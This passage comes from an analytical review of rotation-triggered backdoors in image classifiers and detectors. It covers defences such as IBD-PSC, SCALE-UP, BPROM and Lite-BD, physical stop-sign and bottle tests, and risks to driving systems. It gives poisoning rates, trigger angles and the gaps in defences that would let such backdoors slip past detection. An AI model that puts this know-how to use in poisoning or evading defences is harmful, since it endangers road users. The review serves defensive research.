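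|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.449 | 0.258 | 0.554 | 0.361 |
| TeCo | 0.914 | 0.673 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 0.921 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

STRIP again did about as well as guessing. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC separated most triggered images from clean ones. On GTSRB, IBD-PSC's AUROC was 0.969, compared with 0.829 for TeCo. Xu and colleagues' claim that BATT resists existing defences therefore holds for the detectors they tried but not for these newer ones.

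IBD-PSC works on batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values with a learned multiplier $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. The defender makes five copies of the model and multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in progressively more layers, starting from the last. To decide how many layers to amplify in the first copy, the defender adds layers until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. If $y'$ is the label that the original model gives to an image $x$, the suspicion score is the average confidence in that label over the amplified copies $\hat F_i$:

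$$\mathrm{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\hat F_i(x)_{y'}$$

A score above 0.9 marks the image as triggered. Amplification disturbs the predictions for clean images, while triggered images tend to keep the target label. In one test on a BATT network, amplifying only the 15th normalisation layer fivefold caused the network to give 99% of clean images the target label.

Amplifying from the first layer onwards performed poorly against BATT. *IBD-PSC* suggests that this is because the features of triggered and clean images are too similar in the early layers and separate only later. This is plausible for rotation, since early layers also respond to edges and textures at many orientations in ordinary images.

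The paper also gives a theoretical argument, but it does not really cover rotation because it assumes that a trigger changes the image by a distance far below 1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives a distance of 5.5, and a 16° rotation can easily change an image that much. The evidence for using IBD-PSC against rotation therefore comes from the experiments.

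### False alarms and adaptive attackers

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with a BATT backdoor, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 58% of clean images from the target class and 19% of those from other classes. For IBD-PSC, the rates were 0.9% and 6.9%. If one input in a thousand were triggered, a false-alarm rate of 6.9% would produce about 69 false alarms for every triggered image caught. That might be acceptable in a system that can respond to an alarm by taking another photograph, but not in a car that stops at every alarm.

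Detectors of this kind also depend on the model having a backdoor. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that SCALE-UP's AUROC fell from 0.79 on a BadNets model to 0.51 on a clean one, while TeCo's fell from 0.81 to 0.45. The paper recommends testing the model first and screening inputs only if it appears to have a backdoor. Its BadNets figures are well below those in *IBD-PSC*, which gives SCALE-UP 0.96 and TeCo 0.998 on CIFAR-10. Differences this large between research groups are a good reason for other groups to repeat the BATT tests.

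*IBD-PSC* also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the model to classify clean images correctly even after amplification. Detection of BATT barely declined, and the AUROC was at least 0.979. This attacker is stronger than the usual one in rotation attacks, who controls only the data. But the test kept the 16° trigger, so it does not show whether a different angle or way of preparing the images would evade detection.

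Image preparation could greatly affect how well SCALE-UP detects rotation triggers. SCALE-UP multiplies pixel values, which leaves black pixels black. If BATT's networks respond to black corners, SCALE-UP preserves the trigger while washing out the rest of the picture, which is ideal for detection. With Wu and colleagues' cropped images, the same multiplication could wash out the tilted sign itself, making the backdoor harder to detect.

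*IBD-PSC* did not test cropped images, so the best evidence on detecting rotation without black corners is still Wu and colleagues' finding that four older detectors gave no consistent protection. The newer tests also used poisoning rates between 2% and 10%, far above the 0.01% that was enough for some single-class attacks. The shared author, Yiming Li, is another reason to want the tests repeated independently.

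### Testing the model without its weights

IBD-PSC needs access to the model's weights, which customers of an online service usually do not have. Huang and colleagues' detector, BPROM, needs only the label probabilities the model returns.

BPROM takes images from an unrelated dataset, surrounds them with a frame of adjustable pixels and tunes the frame until the suspect model classifies them as well as it can. Even with the tuned frame, a backdoored model usually classifies them less accurately than a clean one. Huang and colleagues explain that, in a backdoored model, the target label's region of feature space borders the regions of all the other labels, which makes it hard to match the model's classes to those of a clean dataset. A second classifier uses the suspect model's outputs to decide whether that model has a backdoor. To train this classifier, the defender needs about 20 small models,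 some clean and some backdoored.

Huang and colleagues tested 30 clean and 30 backdoored models for each attack. None of the attacks used rotation, and WaNet was the most similar to one that would. BPROM's AUROC for WaNet, calculated over models rather than images, was 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.933 on GTSRB. The paper's figures for older detectors are less dependable. For activation clustering against WaNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC in one table is 0.500, no better than chance, but the F1 score in another is 0.883.

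By the same reasoning, BPROM might detect a rotation backdoor that works on every class, because the target class would again border all the others. A backdoor that only makes the model classify tilted stop signs as speed limit signs would connect just two classes and could be harder to find. Huang and colleagues report that BPROM performs poorly when each class has its own target label.

### How researchers test defences

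The lack of rotation tests is part of a wider problem with how defences are tested. According to *SoK*, over 73% of defences have been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. None of the five attacks in *SoK*'s own experiments was a rotation.

A detector's success against one trigger is often weak evidence that it will catch another. In *SoK*'s tests, Neural Cleanse and two newer model-level detectors generally found BadNets backdoors but missed those from Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct.

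*SoK* recommends running each test several times. In ten repetitions of one BadNets attack, the attack's success rate after defence varied widely for more than half of the defence methods. Repetition matters for rotation too, because activation clustering could have looked either nearly perfect or useless if Wu and colleagues had done only one of their five training runs. *SoK* also recommends testing defences on clean models, which would reveal false alarms like those Huang and colleagues found.

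More recent defences still omit rotation triggers. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten ways of altering an image to disrupt a trigger, including rotating it by 15° and back. Shrinking and re-enlarging the image worked best, so they made this the first stage of their defence, using a neural network to restore the lost detail. If the predicted label does not change, a second stage removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and checks the label again.

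Lite-BD cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 7.2%, but none of those attacks used rotation. Its first stage shrinks and enlarges the image, which leaves a tilted sign tilted. Its second stage removes ring-shaped bands around the centre of the image's frequency spectrum. This would probably not help either, because rotating an image rotates its spectrum by the same angle, so removing a ring takes away detail without straightening the sign. Lite-BD treats an image as clean if its label stays the same through both stages, so it would probably let a tilted stop sign through with the attacker's label.

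## Tests with physical objects

When a backdoor has a high success rate on digitally rotated images, any of several effects of the rotation could be activating it. Software turns the background along with the sign, and it can leave blur, empty corners or a tilted compression grid. When someone turns a real sign, the street behind it stays upright and the photograph has no artifacts from digital rotation. If the backdoor still works, the network has probably learned to respond to the tilt of the sign itself.

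### One stop sign at four angles

Wu and colleagues ran this test outdoors with one real stop sign. They turned it to each of their four trigger angles, checked the tilt with a phone's level app and took 30 photographs per angle against the same background. They then ran the photographs through the road-sign networks from their digital experiments, where software had rotated all the poisoned images. The table shows how often the networks labelled the turned sign as a 20 km/h speed limit.

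| Poisoned training images | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stop signs (0.01%) | 0% | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| 10 stop signs (0.025%) | 24% | 71% | 90% | 86% |
| 20 stop signs (0.05%) | 52% | 88% | 94% | 88% |
| 120 signs of many kinds (0.3%) | 1% | 37% | 66% | 76% |
| 400 signs of many kinds (1%) | 14% | 64% | 93% | 94% |
| 1,200 signs of many kinds (3%) | 49% | 89% | 97% | 98% |

All the networks scored 100% on the upright sign.

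The results at 45° and 90° are the most informative. The octagonal outline looks the same after either turn, and here the background had not moved, so the network must have relied mainly on the lettering.

With 400 poisoned signs of many kinds, the 45° and 90° triggers worked more often on the real stop sign than in the digital test, where both succeeded 81% of the time. The digital rate covers all 43 kinds of sign, and stop signs may be easier to attack than most, so the difference does not show that physical attacks are easier.

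Wu and colleagues do not report how often a clean network mistakes the rotated sign for a 20 km/h limit. Such mistakes probably explain little of the attack's success, because its success rate rose with the number of poisoned images at every angle in both settings.

The sample is small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/90, so each one probably combines predictions from three networks on the same 30 photographs. Photographs of one sign in one place are also very similar, so 90 predictions provide far less evidence than they would for 90 different signs.

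### Why the 15° trigger weakened

The 15° trigger did much worse on the real sign than digitally. With 400 poisoned signs of many kinds, its success rate was 14%, compared with 58% on digital images. The 30° trigger also did worse in this setting when there were few poisoned images. Wu and colleagues suspect that outdoor conditions interfere with small rotations.

The upright background is another possible explanation, because in training a network could have used the tilt of the background as well as that of the sign. Wu and colleagues conclude that their networks learned little from the background. The results at large angles support this, but at 15° the lettering tilts only slightly, so losing the background cue could matter more. The photographs also lacked traces of software rotation, such as blur. Rotating only the sign in a digital image would help separate these explanations, but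 Wu and colleagues do not report doing so.

The test may also have been unusually sensitive to small errors in the angle. In the angle model from the theory section, the boundary for a 15° trigger at a 1% poisoning rate was 15.2°, almost exactly the angle of the real sign. The signs in a digital test set lean slightly one way or the other before they are rotated, so roughly half of them cross the boundary afterward. The physical test used one sign at one tilt, and if the photographer held the camera two degrees off level throughout, all 30 photographs would shift in the same direction.

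### Compression, noise and blur

Cameras and storage degrade images, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor still works on degraded images. They used the photographs of the real sign and the networks trained with 20 poisoned stop signs.

JPEG compression down to a quality setting of 10% and strong random noise each lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10%. Blur lowered it by about 30% as the width of the blurring window grew from 1 to 10 pixels, after which the rate stayed roughly level up to 43 pixels. Wu and colleagues conclude that the larger trigger angles remain effective under blur.

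They do not report how the networks labelled the upright sign under the same conditions. Without that comparison, the results for strong blur are hard to interpret, because a network that can barely recognise a heavily blurred sign might give the 20 km/h label whether or not the sign is turned.

### A real bottle

Wu and colleagues also filmed a real bottle that was not in the training set. After the misclassification attack, the detector labelled the rotated bottle "person" with more than 80% confidence. After the hiding attack, its confidence in the label "bottle" fell below the 50% threshold for reporting an object.

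These tests are video demonstrations without a success rate. The "person" label is stronger evidence than a missed bottle. A clean detector would rarely make that labeling mistake, but the clean detector missed about half of the pasted bottles turned by 30°.

In the digital experiments, the detector could have responded to the unnatural edges of the pasted bottles. The video shows a real bottle, which has no such edges, so the backdoor can work without them.

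### Photographs from an iPhone

Xu and colleagues photographed "some real-world traffic signs" with an iPhone. Their road-sign network with the 16° trigger gave the target label, a 30 km/h speed limit, to every photograph at the trigger angle and the correct label to every photograph at the other angles.

They do not say how many signs or photographs they used, so a perfect score is hard to judge. Ten successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% at the 95% confidence level.

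It is also unclear whether they rotated the signs or the phone. The figure caption describes pictures "taken by a camera with different angles", which suggests that they may have tilted the phone. In that case, the background would have tilted with the sign, as in a digitally rotated image. The photographs would still show that the backdoor does not need black corners, but not that it responds to the sign's rotation alone. The tilted background could be one reason why the 16° trigger worked every time while Wu and colleagues' 15° trigger often failed.

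### Distance and viewpoint

Wu and colleagues chose rotation partly because an object's tilt in the picture changes little as a camera moves towards it, whereas its size changes constantly. This holds for a camera that approaches head-on, but a view from the side distorts the angle. Suppose a flat sign turns by $\theta$ in its own plane and a distant, level camera views it from $\varphi$ to one side. The picture shrinks horizontally by a factor of $\cos\varphi$, so the line of text and the upright strokes of the letters lean by different amounts:

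$$\theta_{\text{text}}=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\tan\theta}{\cos\varphi}\right),\qquad \theta_{\text{strokes}}=\arctan(\tan\theta\,\cos\varphi)$$

When a sign rotated by 15° is viewed from 45° to the side, its lines of text appear tilted by 21° and the vertical strokes of its letters by 11°. Neither study reports how a rotation backdoor responds to such a view.

Tests of other physical triggers have covered a much wider range of conditions than the stop-sign test. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes taking 100 consecutive frames in each of several regions, at distances of 1 to 5 metres and camera angles from 15° to 165°. In *CIS-BA* (2025), Zhao, Lang and colleagues used the position of one object relative to another as the trigger, such as an umbrella above a person's head. Their nine videos contain 17,100 frames, filmed at distances of up to 17 metres and in lighting from indoors to bright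 sun. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate photographs would.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that attackers can rotate only a few kinds of object in the real world. They can tilt a sign or a bottle, for example, but would struggle to tilt a bus.

### What happens in a complete driving system

The road-sign networks receive a picture already cropped to one sign. A car first has to find the sign and then combine information from many frames.

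Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sticker attacks from earlier research on four commercial car models. These attacks were designed to fool an ordinary network and involve no backdoor. They had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although some attacks worked every time against particular functions.

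The low rate does not directly apply to backdoors, because the sticker attacks were designed on other networks, whereas a backdoor attacker has already influenced the network in the car. But Wang and colleagues also found a common design feature that would affect both kinds of attack. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed the sign. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

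Suppose that a backdoor works with probability $p$ at each of $n$ moments, independently. Then

$$P(\text{real sign never detected})=p^n,\qquad P(\text{false sign detected})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p=0.94$, the rate for 20 poisoned stop signs at 45°, then over ten moments the car would miss the stop sign 54% of the time and would almost certainly detect a false speed limit. If $p=0.14$, it would almost never miss the stop sign but would detect a false limit 78% of the time. A real sign keeps the same tilt throughout, so the frames are not independent and the two probabilities would be closer together. No published test has put a rotation backdoor into a complete driving system.

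### Signs that lean by accident

A stop sign that a collision has bent by 15° in the direction of the trigger can activate a backdoor. The test on the real sign gives a direct estimate of the risk for a 15° trigger. The network would misread the bent sign in 14% of photographs if it was trained with 400 poisoned signs of many kinds, and in 52% if it was trained with 20 poisoned stop signs. For a 30° trigger, the vulnerable range in digital tests starts at 25°, so the bent sign should usually be safe. The angle model, with a natural spread of 5° and a poisoning rate of 1%, gives about a 1% chance of the target label. For a 45° trigger, the chance is practically zero.

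Xu and colleagues' 16° trigger is a greater concern because the bent sign's angle is only one degree away, and nearby angles sometimes activate that backdoor too.

How often this would happen depends on how many signs lean, which none of these studies measured. If, for example, one stop sign in 500 leaned by about 15°, and half of these leaned in the trigger's direction, the network would misread about one photograph in 7,000 because of bent signs at the 14% rate, and about one in 1,900 at the 52% rate. These errors would be unevenly spread, since a car that passes the same bent sign every day could misread it repeatedly.

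A tilted camera can have the same effect. When a motorcycle leans into a curve, the whole scene rotates in its camera's image, including the background. That image resembles the poisoned training images more closely than a photo of a bent sign does.

Accidental activation could also expose the attack. Ordinary errors on tilted signs would probably produce various wrong labels. If a developer found in their records that signs tilted at similar angles kept getting the same wrong label, they would have reason to test the network on rotations through all 360 degrees.

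### Poses as triggers for robots

Two papers use the joint angles of a robot arm at the start of a task as the trigger. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a real arm to the trigger pose, while *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) digitally adds an offset to the joint readings, whatever pose the arm is in.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the case of a rotated road sign. In a simulated kitchen, an upside-down cup activated a backdoor in the model controlling a robot and made the robot fail its task. With the cup upright or on its side, the robot failed only about 10% of the time, so the backdoor depended on the cup's orientation, not just its presence. However, the attacker controlled the training, and the experiments on a real robot used other triggers, such as a lid on a cup or a bag in the background.

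### Deployed systems

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a rotation trigger in a deployed system. A July 2026 memo on data poisoning from INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, gives four examples, none involving rotation. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulations of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, a Russian-linked network of websites, and altered data for a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin.

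The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no one has tried. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) notes that such incidents do not seem to be widespread so far, but there are few public records. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and found only 32 incidents. It adds that published accounts often omit crucial information about the company and the AI application.

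A rotation backdoor would be especially easy to overlook. Networks without a backdoor also misread tilted objects, so an investigator who had only a photograph of the sign and the wrong label could not tell an attack from a common error. To tell them apart, the investigator would need access to the network or to the training data with its mislabelled images.
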